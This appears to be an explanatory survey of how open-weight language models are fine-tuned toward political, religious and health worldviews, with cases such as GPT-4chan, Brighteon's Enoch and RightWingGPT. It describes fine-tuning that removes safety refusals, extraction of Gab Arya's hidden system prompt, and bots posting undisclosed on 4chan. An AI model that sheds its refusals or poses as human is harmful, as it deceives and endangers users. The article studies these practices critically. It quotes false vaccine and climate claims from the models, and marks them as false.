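# Open-weight AI models fine-tuned to political, religious and national values

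## How an open model's values are changed, and how the change is measured

An open-weight language model is an AI system for producing text whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known examples. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces for a given input. Anyone who has them can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data of their own choosing. Most fine-tuning has a practical aim, such as better code, but some aims to change which moral, political or religious positions the model takes. This is called value customisation. Political activists, churches, Muslim developers, health campaigners, companies and states have all tried it.

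An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that most open models come as weights alone, without the training code or data. Developers post the weights on sites such as Hugging Face, where others download them and build on them. The original developer then has little practical means of seeing what people do with the copies, let alone undoing it.

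### How a chat model is made

Few developers publish every step in building a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit.

Training begins with pretraining, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and many opinions, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

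Post-training turns the base model into one that answers prompts. The Olmo team trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model first on about 2.25 million prompts with good responses, then on 200,000 pairs of responses, one better than the other, and finally on about 100,000 prompts for which automatic checkers scored the model's attempts. About 86,000 of the example responses and 12,000 of the pairs came from safety datasets. Examples like these lead a chat model to refuse a request for help with a crime, because they make a refusal the likely continuation. Developers also make political choices during post-training. The Olmo team had taken many of its example responses from Chinese models, and it removed those whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values".

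The whole run took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end graphics processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining took roughly 47 of those days and post-training took nine. Someone who downloads the weights can skip pretraining and redo only part of post-training, usually with far less data. The new training can overwrite whatever the original developer taught at that stage, including refusals.

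### The techniques

Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training. The maker feeds the model large amounts of plain text, such as a community's books or forum posts, before teaching it to answer as an assistant. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used about 20 billion tokens for continued pretraining, compared with roughly 100,000 prompt-and-response pairs for instruction training. Later stages do not fully erase the effect. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave copies of a small model different text at the very end of pretraining, in one case text about safety, and then put them through identical post-training. The copies still differed in how they handled harmful requests.

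Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. For a prompt x with an example answer y, training lowers −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the model. SFT seems to set most of a chat model's expressed values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions of Llama and Qwen models on subjects such as immigration throughout training. A 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on real conversations between users and a chatbot became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration within the first tenth of training. The same starting model, trained on a synthetic set of everyday instructions called Alpaca, became 15 points more likely to answer in support of immigration. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration.

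Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers. In its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. For each answer, the method computes s = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), the log of how much more likely the answer is under the model being trained, π, than under a frozen copy, π₀. The loss is −log σ(β(s₁ − s₂)), with s₁ for the preferred answer and s₂ for the rejected one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. Training thus raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate scoring model and the round of reinforcement learning that earlier methods needed, which made preference training practical for small teams. The effect on a model's values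 depends on how the paired answers differ. Bhatia and colleagues found that a standard preference collection barely changed a model's values, because the two answers in a pair mostly took the same side. The values did change when they built pairs that took opposite sides.

Reinforcement learning against a judge's score needs no example answers. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a second language model, the judge, gives each a score between 0 and 1. Ettinger and colleagues then subtract the group's average from each score. If four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely, and leaves the second alone. Their judge rated general quality, but a developer can use the same method to train values by instructing the judge to rate loyalty to a creed or a party line.

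Changing every weight in a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap alternative. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small add-on beside them, called an adapter. Where the original model uses a weight matrix W, the adapted one uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, r (the rank) is the dimension they share, and α is a constant that scales their effect. B starts as all zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original model. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 64, B measures 4,096 by 64 and A measures 64 by 4,096, so together they hold 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many as the full matrix. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and their rank-4 adapter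 took up 35 megabytes. A file that size is easy to share, and its user can merge it into the model's weights permanently or swap it for another adapter.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning on the small and medium-sized datasets typical of post-training, but falls behind when the data exceed the adapter's capacity. Continued pretraining is the usual example. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarizes earlier tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama, in which even adapters of rank 256 closed the gap with full fine-tuning only for instruction training. So a church with a few thousand questions and answers probably loses little by using LoRA, while one that wants the model to learn a whole theological library may lose more.

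A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before whatever the user types. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech described it to 404 Media as text "secretly added to the user prompt". It can quickly shift a chatbot's politics without changing the model's weights. In July 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, complained that its answers had moved to the right, and one expert attributed this to a change in the system prompt, Fortune (2025) reported. The new text told Grok to assume that some media information is biased. The old behaviour returns when the operator removes the text, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its new positions in every copy that people download.

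### Which models count as cases

A model counts as a case of value customisation if its maker trained its weights, rather than only prompting it, and declared which values the training was meant to instil. The models that the project AI for the Church publishes for Christian organisations meet both conditions. Its developers trained Llama-2-chat-7B, which Meta had already post-trained, on 30,000 question-and-answer pairs drawn from the users of a Bible chat service. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and the developers removed those on doctrinal points where they thought it unreliable. They then made versions for particular denominations, including a Catholic one. Research experiments count on the same terms, since the researchers say in advance which way they mean to push the model. The Alpaca-trained Llama that drifted towards supporting immigration does not count, because nobody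 intended that change.

Arya, the chatbot of the far-right social network Gab, is excluded here because there is no good evidence of whether or how its weights were changed. Gab's intentions are fairly clear, since its chief executive has promoted Arya as the only model that consistently lands in the right-wing quadrant of a political test. In ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a study of chatbots and extremism, Arya gave 162 high-risk responses out of 180. Gilbert reports in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that users coaxed Arya into listing its instructions, which included believing that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated and opposing vaccines. But those instructions were a system prompt, which doesn't change a model's weights. *Gab AI*, an article by FCAS, a campaign group against antisemitism, asserts that the underlying model learned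 from posts on Gab, but concedes that there is no public information on how Gab trained or fine-tuned it. The starting model is also unknown, so there is nothing to compare Arya with.

### Four questions for every case

Each model can be assessed on how its values changed, what the change cost, and how it affected the model's capabilities (such as mathematics, reasoning and recall) and safety behaviour. Safety behaviour means whether the model still refuses seriously harmful requests and avoids volunteering hateful or dangerous content. Everything except cost requires a comparison with the starting model.

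Values are the hardest to measure. One approach is to give the model a questionnaire written for people, such as the Political Compass, which plots the answers on a political grid, though such tests are less reliable for models than they look. Another is to ask open questions and have a second language model judge the replies. PoliTune, a project described in Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned*, used both. For the second, it asked its models for their opinions on topics such as public education and had a GPT model place each reply on a scale from strongly left to strongly right.

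Bhatia and colleagues measured the change more systematically. They collected five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Averaging these estimates over each topic gives a profile that researchers can compare before and after training. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and found 92% agreement. That is reassuring for simple judgments, such as whether an answer is for or against immigration, but it doesn't show whether a judge can do the harder task of telling sound Calvinist doctrine from a plausible imitation.

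Changing a model's values takes data, hardware and time. Sherief Reda, who led the PoliTune work, said that "about a day on a laptop" could override the results of millions of dollars of training. That figure probably leaves out failed attempts, which can add up. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates side by side for the SFT stage alone before settling on a final version, and they lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to technical faults. The figure also leaves out the work of training the starting model, which somebody else paid for.

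Public benchmarks measure capabilities, and free software runs many of them automatically. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench Hard has difficult reasoning problems. The maker runs the starting model and the fine-tuned one on the same questions and compares the scores. Bhatia and colleagues did this with MMLU and several other tests and found no decline. These scores are useful but can miss narrow changes. If a model became quite wrong about vaccines but stayed as good at algebra, its average score would barely change.

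Researchers test a model's safety behaviour by sending it a set of harmful requests and counting how often it complies. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) lists several standard sets, including HarmBench, from which it uses 320 prompts, and AdvBench, from which it uses 1,094. To identify refusals, researchers often use a trained classifier such as WildGuard, which classifies replies by their meaning rather than by stock phrases of apology. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so careful testers also include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as those in FalseReject.

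Makers of fine-tuned models seldom report this last kind of test. Han and Takahashi collected the descriptions that accompany such models on Hugging Face and had a language model read those that mentioned training or safety. Of 2,688 models derived from four small starting models, 1,067 had descriptions that stated the model's intended task, but only 147, about 5%, had descriptions that mentioned any safety aim or measure. Of the 3,353 models derived from Llama 3.1 8B, 324 had descriptions that mentioned one, just under 10%. These counts overstate the makers' attention to safety, because some descriptions were included only for saying that the maker had removed the model's refusals.

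Better-known models come with fuller descriptions, but these also say little about safety testing. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 model descriptions. More than 90% give the architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but safety evaluation is often mentioned with little detail. Chae and colleagues found safety fields in three quarters of the descriptions of the 500 most-downloaded models, but these often contained only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" and didn't describe any test.

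Safety tests are missing partly because nobody requires them. The safety section of the standard template is optional, and Chae and colleagues found no relation between how often people download a model and how thoroughly its developer documents safety. The other reason is probably that makers have little to gain from such tests. A maker who wants to show that a model speaks for a church or a party needs evidence about its values. Benchmark scores show that the model is still useful, and reporting a low cost encourages others to copy the method. A test with harmful requests does none of this, and it may reveal a problem that the maker then has to fix or explain. AI for the Church describes its data, its starting model and its handling of doctrine, but reports no safety test.

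## Models trained on a community's own writing: 4chan and Brighteon

The most direct way to give a model a community's outlook is to train it on the community's own writing. Nobody has to write example answers or decide which opinions to include. The model learns to continue the text and picks up its opinions, vocabulary and mistakes. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, did this in 2022 with posts from the message board 4chan. Mike Adams, who founded the alternative-health site Natural News and the video platform Brighteon, has done it since 2024 with a large collection of health and survivalist material. Both men said the training had made their models more truthful.

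### GPT-4chan

Kilcher started from GPT-J, an open-weight base model with 6 billion parameters that its developers had never trained to refuse anything. He trained it on Raiders of the Lost Kek, a public dataset of about three and a half years of posts, from 2016 to 2019, on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, /pol/. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, puts the total at 134.5 million posts. Users of /pol/ post anonymously and with little moderation. *Automated Trolling*, a university case study, describes the board as an incubator for new expressions of misogyny and racism.

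In *gpt-4chan*, the model card (description) he posted with the model on Hugging Face as ykilcher, Kilcher says he fine-tuned GPT-J for a single pass over the data, following the standard guide. According to the card, the model is meant to reproduce text like its training data, which here means text with the outlook of /pol/. The project took roughly three months, according to Andrey Kurenkov's detailed account in The Gradient (2022).

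Kilcher then connected the model to 4chan without telling its users. Ten bots posted about 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods, which Mellor reports was about a tenth of all posts on the board. Some users suspected a government agent or a team of people. Others guessed that it was a bot, partly because it posted in so many threads. Its blank posts eventually revealed that it was one. People on /pol/ often post a picture with no text, and the model had learned to leave the text empty but couldn't attach a picture.

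Kilcher was pleased that the bots could discuss events more recent than their training data. This shows little more than that the model still wrote fluently and could follow a conversation, because incoherent abuse is normal on /pol/ and readers there would have overlooked many errors.

On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the project. He also released the model's weights on Hugging Face, the code to run it on a server, and a website where anyone could try it. He did not release the code for the bots, but offered the logs of their conversations to researchers who contacted him.

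### The dispute over the release

Critics objected to both the bots and the release of the weights, often together. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion thread on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on 4chan and test it, but asked why Kilcher had let it publish 30,000 unfiltered posts. KCramer had also tried the demo with four harmless posts from a social media feed, and counted three of the replies as going badly wrong. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews and the Rothschilds. Four prompts are a tiny sample, but Kilcher didn't dispute that the model was vile, and his own model card warned of racism, sexism and antisemitism.

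Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, made the fullest case against the release. She too saw nothing wrong with building and studying the model, but she argued that the bots had already shown what someone could do with it. She said they had exposed people, many of them probably teenagers, to discriminatory content without their knowledge, and that no research ethics board would have approved this. She wanted Hugging Face to treat the weights as hospitals treat patient data, requiring researchers to apply, describe their project and sign an agreement before downloading them.

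Kilcher replied in KCramer's thread by asking for one concrete harm caused by the release that nobody could have caused with GPT-J, the older GPT-2 or a list of swear words. He also argued that the bots were irrelevant to the Hugging Face page, which only stored the files. Elsewhere he called the experiment a prank, and said that most sites require a login and would block the kind of automatic posting he had done.

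Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have discouraged it. But after a long internal debate, the company decided to keep the model, on the condition that the model card and video carried clear warnings and that visitors couldn't run the model on the page. Delangue thought the field would learn from seeing what such data does to a model, especially since some of it already ends up in other models' pretraining data. Users pointed out that disabling the demo did little good, because the danger was that someone would download the weights and generate posts in bulk.

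Hugging Face then rushed out a feature requiring people to request access, and soon afterwards disabled access altogether. By then, The Gradient reports, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. One user had also put a copy of the weights on the Internet Archive. Later that month Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model, and hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it.

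Kilcher's challenge was fair, since GPT-J and the 4chan posts were both free and a capable engineer could have repeated his work. Kurenkov answered that many people can program but know little about machine learning, and that for them Kilcher had completed the first several steps of building a hate-speech bot. He also compared demanding a documented victim to publishing a malware kit and pointing out, days later, that nobody had yet reported any damage. Kurenkov seems right that the release added some risk, though it is hard to say how much. None of the critics he quotes could identify a downloader who had used the model against anyone, but such a case would be hard to spot among ordinary anonymous abuse.

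The benefits to research were real but didn't depend on an open release. Kilcher suggested, for example, using the model to detect toxic text. For a given text x, a researcher computes

log π₄(x) − log π₀(x)

where π₄ is the probability that GPT-4chan assigns to the text and π₀ is the probability that GPT-J assigns to it. A high value means the text resembles /pol/ more than it resembles ordinary writing. Kilcher reported promising first results. But a researcher could have asked him for the weights by email, just as he required for the bots' logs. Kurenkov lists four earlier projects that trained models to generate hate speech, mostly to improve its detection, and none of them released such a model. In Kilcher's defence, he had contacted Hugging Face before the release, and one of its employees later said that the company should probably have asked him to wait until it could restrict access.

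### Was GPT-4chan more truthful?

Kilcher said in his video that the model was more truthful "than any other GPT out there", according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. He based this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because they believe a popular myth, such as what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds. In one form of the test, the model writes an answer, and a person or a specially trained GPT-3 model judges whether it is true. In the other, the tester computes the probability that the model assigns to each answer in a fixed list of true and false ones. People gave true answers to 94% of the questions, according to *Benchmark Study 2 TruthfulQA*, a summary of the original paper. The best model that the test's designers, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, tried in 2021 did so for 58%.

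GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on the multiple-choice form, but all three models did worse than random guessing, according to The Gradient. If each question has one true answer and three false ones, guessing scores 25% on average. A model trained on text that repeats a myth thousands of times will tend to pick the myth, so over many such questions it will score below 25%. Anything that weakens this tendency will raise the score towards 25%, even if the model learns nothing true. Kurenkov thought this was the most likely explanation for GPT-4chan's result, and that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would have raised the score further.

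Weaker models had done well on TruthfulQA before. Lin, Hilton and Evans found that the largest models were generally the least truthful, because they learn human misconceptions more thoroughly. A small model could therefore outscore a large one without having learned more facts.

GPT-4chan also scored better when it had to write its own answers, but the scoring rules make this less impressive. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting something false, so a refusal, an expression of doubt or a true remark about something else will pass. A model that ignores the question, as posters on /pol/ often do, can therefore score well. For this reason, the test also rates how informative answers are, and a truthfulness score means little without that rating. The GPT-3 judge may also have been less accurate on 4chan's style of writing, which was unlike the answers it was trained to mark.

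Mellor reports that Kilcher accepted that the benchmark might be at fault. Kilcher later said he had meant to expose its flaws, but Kurenkov could find no place where Kilcher had presented the result that way. The score doesn't support the claim in the video. KCramer's harmless sentence about climate change had led the model to produce an antisemitic falsehood, and a model can learn many falsehoods of that kind while its average score on a list of popular myths rises.

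### Brighteon's Neo and Enoch

Adams announced his project in December 2023, promising a free chatbot that would run offline, beyond the control of technology and drug companies, and draw on millions of documents by more than 1,000 authors. The first models appeared in April 2024 under the name Neo. On his Health Ranger channel, Adams credited them to his non-profit, the Consumer Wellness Center, and named the two models they were built on. One was Microsoft's small Phi-2 model. (Adams gives its size as 1.7 billion parameters, but Microsoft's figure is 2.7 billion.) The other was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that a developer, Eric Hartford, had already retrained to be "uncensored", meaning it no longer refused requests.

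Adams trained both models for three passes over his data. He reported that this raised Phi-2's score from 54 to 79 on his own "LLM Reality Check", a set of 100 questions on medicine, science, history, nutrition, finance and other subjects. He gave no score for the Mistral version and warned that it needed more training. He also published Neo-Phi-2's response to a request to list the crimes of vaccine manufacturers. The first item was the intentional poisoning of millions of people with mercury-laced vaccines, for which there is no evidence. The request was leading, and Adams didn't publish the original Phi-2's response to it, so it is hard to tell how much the training contributed.

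Enoch followed in July 2025, first as a free website. Adams promoted it on the Brighteon channel as "trained on reality" and said his company had built it for less than $2 million over about 20 months. That is a lot for fine-tuning, and not far below the computing cost of all of Olmo 3. The figure presumably includes staff and the collection and cleaning of documents, but Adams gave no breakdown.

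By November 2025 people could download Enoch as a 12-billion-parameter model. According to Brighteon, a company called Above Phone was selling phones and laptops with the model installed. The devices ran it at five or six tokens per second without a graphics processor or an internet connection. Nobody can remotely switch off or correct a copy on such a device, which Adams considered the main attraction.

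The download's model card, Consumer Wellness Center's *CWC Mistral Nemo 12B V2 q4 k m*, lists Mistral Nemo, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, as the starting point. It isn't clear whether Adams used the base version or the one Mistral trained to follow instructions. *Mistral Nemo 12B CWC Enoch 251014 GGUF*, a repost of the same file by another user, etemiz, lists the base version, but etemiz didn't train the model. The difference matters for judging safety because only the instruction-trained version might have had refusals that further training could remove.

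The card's account of the training is also hard to interpret. It describes supervised fine-tuning on more than 100 million pages of science papers, books, articles and transcripts that an algorithm selected. If a page holds about 500 tokens, that would be 50 billion tokens, more than twice as many as Frankle and colleagues used for continued pretraining. Since supervised fine-tuning needs example answers, Adams's team may have turned some of the pages into questions and answers, or the figure may be the size of the library they chose the training data from. The card also attributes the model's new outlook to "vector db alterations". A vector database is a separate store of documents that some chatbots search before answering, and fine-tuning doesn't alter it.

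The release is a single compressed file of roughly 7.5 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a phone, in which each weight takes up a little under five bits on average. The model card doesn't provide the training data, the code or the uncompressed weights, and its text states no licence terms. Adams didn't need permission to modify Nemo and pass it on, because Mistral published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone do both. The page showed 734 downloads in a month, not including copies on phones or use of the website.

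Enoch's model card claims that its training overcomes a "pro-pharma bias found in nearly all base models" and that it outperforms far larger models, but gives no benchmark scores. Adams has said that it beats ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini on the topics that matter. The answers he chose to publish are the best evidence of what the training did. In one, Enoch agrees that climate change is a hoax and states that global temperatures haven't risen for two decades, though the ten years to 2024 were the warmest on record. The same answer contradicts itself by describing the "current warming trend" as natural and blaming it on the sun.

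There seems to be no published independent test of Neo's or Enoch's capabilities or safety behaviour. *AHA Leaderboard* (2025) ranks language models, including Adams's Neo models, on about 1,000 mostly controversial questions. It doesn't test Neo independently, because its creator uses Neo as one of several sources of correct answers. Other models gain points by agreeing with Neo, and two further language models decide whether the answers match. A high score on the health questions therefore shows that a model agrees with models like Adams's, but doesn't show whether those models are right.

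The main medical criticism was published before the chatbot could be tested. In *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (Respectful Insolence, 2023), the surgeon David Gorski argued that a model is only as good as its training data, and that Adams's data, which he expected to come largely from Adams's own websites, were small and very biased. He noted that Adams makes money from the supplements he promotes. He also wondered whether the chatbot would be an old search engine under a new name, and whether other promoters of pseudoscience would build their own.

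Gorski was wrong to doubt that Adams would release a real language model. His point about size was also weak, because Adams was fine-tuning an existing model, which takes far less data than building one. He was right about the bias, though, as Adams's sample answers show. It is still unknown how often Enoch gives dangerous medical advice to someone who asks a neutral question. Adams's samples can't show this, because he picked them and several of the prompts assume their own conclusions.

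### A change of outlook presented as a gain in truth

Kilcher and Adams had very different motives, but each offered a test score as evidence that a new worldview had made a model more truthful. Kilcher used a public benchmark that can give a model a higher score for forgetting. Adams wrote his own questions and decided which answers were correct. If he counted the answers he believes about vaccines as correct, the rise from 54 to 79 is probably decent evidence that the training moved Phi-2 towards his views, but it is no evidence that the model became more accurate.

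Because the makers trained their models on a community's writing, they could hardly have changed the models' values without also changing their factual claims. Training on text makes whole passages more probable, and in passages about vaccines, distrust of drug companies usually appears alongside the false statement about mercury. Enoch's answer on climate change likewise uses the claim that temperatures have stayed flat to attack climate scientists. Experiments with pseudoscientific training data have since measured how far such errors spread to other subjects.

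Models can keep some abilities through this kind of training, so a general benchmark might miss the damage. In another of Adams's samples, Enoch gives a clear recipe for steeping rosemary in alcohol, and the 4chan bots could keep up a conversation. To keep Adams's suspicion of drug companies without damaging the model's medical knowledge, someone would have to separate his opinions from his factual claims in the training text. There is no sign that Adams tried to do this, and he would have had little reason to, since he believes the factual claims.

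## Models tuned to the political left and right

A developer can give a model particular politics by writing or selecting example answers that take one side and training the model to imitate them, rather than training it on a community's raw posts. Most of the researchers who have done this wanted to show how easy it is. Their models moved in the intended direction on political questionnaires, but those questionnaires are a poor guide to what the training changed.

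### RightWingGPT and its companions

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, built RightWingGPT, an early and widely discussed example of a politically tuned model. He had given ChatGPT 15 political questionnaires, and its answers were left-leaning on 14 of them. In *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), he describes how he then built a model with the opposite politics. He meant it to favour the traditional family and Christian morality, low taxes, light regulation, patriotism and a strong military, and to accept some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism.

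Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes Rozado as saying he chose this mixture to make the model roughly a mirror image of ChatGPT on the Political Compass. The test's horizontal axis runs from economic left (−10) to right (10), and its vertical axis from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (10). Rozado reflected ChatGPT's position across the diagonal y = −x, which turns (x, y) into (−y, −x). For example, a left-libertarian model at (−4, −6) would have its counterpart at (6, 4), on the authoritarian right.

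Rozado made RightWingGPT from Davinci, a GPT-3 model closely related to ChatGPT, by sending his data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI didn't publish Davinci's weights, and the finished model ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could have withdrawn it at any time. RightWingGPT and its later companion models were therefore never open-weight.

Accounts of the training data differ on the number of longer answers. *Danger in the Machine* gives 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political tests and 224 longer answers. Rozado's original announcement, as quoted in a forum thread called *The Crazy Years*, gives the same 354 but 489 longer answers, and a total of 5,282 prompt-and-answer pairs. Most of the difference between the answers listed and that total comes from paraphrases of his examples, which Rozado had another OpenAI model write. By these counts, he collected between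 578 and 843 answers himself. Neither account explains why the counts of longer answers differ.

Rozado put the computing cost of trying out, training and testing the model at less than $300, not counting his own time.

Rozado tested RightWingGPT on questionnaires that he hadn't used for training, and it consistently gave right-of-centre answers. But political questionnaires tend to ask about the same subjects, so training the model on 354 answers to such questions also prepared it for these tests. He also invited some people to a private demonstration, and all of them agreed that the model leaned right. This is useful evidence because they could ask their own questions, though Rozado chose the participants and didn't say how many there were.

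For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado built a new version of RightWingGPT from a later OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, along with two companion models. The new version used far more data than the first, so figures for "RightWingGPT" can differ depending on the version.

| Model | Main sources of text | Snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, Bill McKibben, Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
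| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, Roger Scruton, Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, Steve McIntosh's *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

The data for all three also included answers that gpt-3.5-turbo had written on request. Rozado trained each model for two passes over its data and gave it 11 political tests. RightWingGPT scored on the right, LeftWingGPT on the left, and DepolarizingGPT closer to the centre. For comparison, 24 ordinary chat models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and −4.2 on the social axis.

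### PoliTune

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) did the same with two open-weight models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. For the right-leaning versions, the researchers started from posts on Truth Social, which has a mostly conservative audience. For the left-leaning ones, they used posts from Democratic-leaning Reddit communities.

Training on unstructured text did little to move a model's position on the Political Compass, so the team had a larger model, Llama3-70B, turn the posts into examples. Llama3-70B first threw out posts that were low-quality or didn't fit the intended ideology, then wrote an instruction that each remaining post could plausibly answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples for SFT. For DPO, it also wrote pairs of its own answers to an instruction, one expressing the intended ideology and one opposing it. This produced 2,800 pairs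 for the right and 2,300 for the left.

One of the right-leaning pairs is about how to check sources on geopolitical history. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected answer recommends cross-checking several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Training on this pair changes the model's standards of evidence along with its politics, so carefully constructed data can have the same problem as Brighteon's documents.

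The team trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 on a single Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics card rather than the laptop that Reda mentioned to Brown University. Running the 70-billion-parameter model took additional computing.

During training, Agiza and colleagues repeatedly asked each model about its ideology, the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). The right-leaning Llama's scores rose close to 20, and the left-leaning one's fell. Their positions on the Political Compass shifted in the same directions. The team published most of these results as graphs without final figures, so the size of the change is hard to compare with other work. The team didn't test the models' general capabilities or whether they refused harmful requests.

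The sample answers suggest that SFT and DPO affected quality differently. Llama wrote short, lower-case replies after SFT on the posts and full arguments after DPO. A left-leaning Mistral called itself a libertarian and ended its reply with the stray words "can't afford it". The SFT version of Llama strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, but the reason it gave, that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy, is a reason to disagree. A questionnaire would record only the strong agreement.

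### Five positions instead of two

Political actors usually want something more specific than "left" or "right". In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025), Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos tried to teach Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3 five American political positions: progressive left, left, centre, right and conservative right.

The researchers collected 250,760 statements by 447 politicians and placed each politician on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), based on who had sponsored bills together. They sorted the politicians into five groups, then had GPT-4o rewrite the statements as first-person opinions and add matching questions. This left about 21,800 question-and-answer pairs. In other exercises, the models ranked statements, filled gaps in party manifestos and identified the subjects of bills. The researchers trained each model first towards a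 broad political side and then towards a specific position, using LoRA on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

On questionnaires, fine-tuning worked much better than a prompt that named the ideology. Prompting alone put the progressive and centrist models 2.4 points apart on the economic axis of the Political Compass, while fine-tuning put them 7.4 points apart. Neighbouring positions remained hard to tell apart. The progressive and left models differed by 1.0 point and the right and conservative-right models by 1.9, and neither difference was statistically significant.

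The team also asked the models whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 real bills, and placed them on the same scale as members of Congress. The advantage of fine-tuning was much less clear in this test. Real progressive members averaged 0.11. Llama-3 scored 0.11 and Mistral 0.12 with a prompt alone, but 0.26 and 0.23 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did bring both models closer to real members on the moderate right. The description of each bill included its sponsor's party, so a model could do fairly well by supporting one party's bills regardless of their content.

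### Models that decline to take sides

Most political tests require an answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", but developers often train chat models to avoid taking sides. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), Wachter, Radloff and colleagues designed a test that counts avoidance separately. They made left-leaning and right-leaning versions of GPT-3.5 and of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.2 1B. They asked these versions and the untuned models to respond freely to 105 statements about economic and social policy, 105 times per statement. Another language model sorted the responses into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

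The analysis uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its standard form, the probability that a model avoids a given statement is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's tendency to avoid taking sides, and β is the level of that tendency at which a model avoids the statement half the time. α measures how sharply the statement separates evasive models from outspoken ones. With α = 1, a model whose θ is 2 above β avoids the statement 88% of the time. Fitting these values to the data gives more weight to informative statements, whereas an ordinary quiz uses weights its author chose. A second stage estimates the left or right slant of the remaining answers in a similar way.

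The share of responses that avoided taking a side fell dramatically:

| Starting model | Untuned | Left-tuned | Right-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

The biggest change was that the tuned models gave opinions at all. GPT-3.5 showed hardly any political leaning before tuning, so it would be misleading to describe the right-tuned version as a left-wing model that had moved to the right. The tuned versions also differed from each other in the expected direction.

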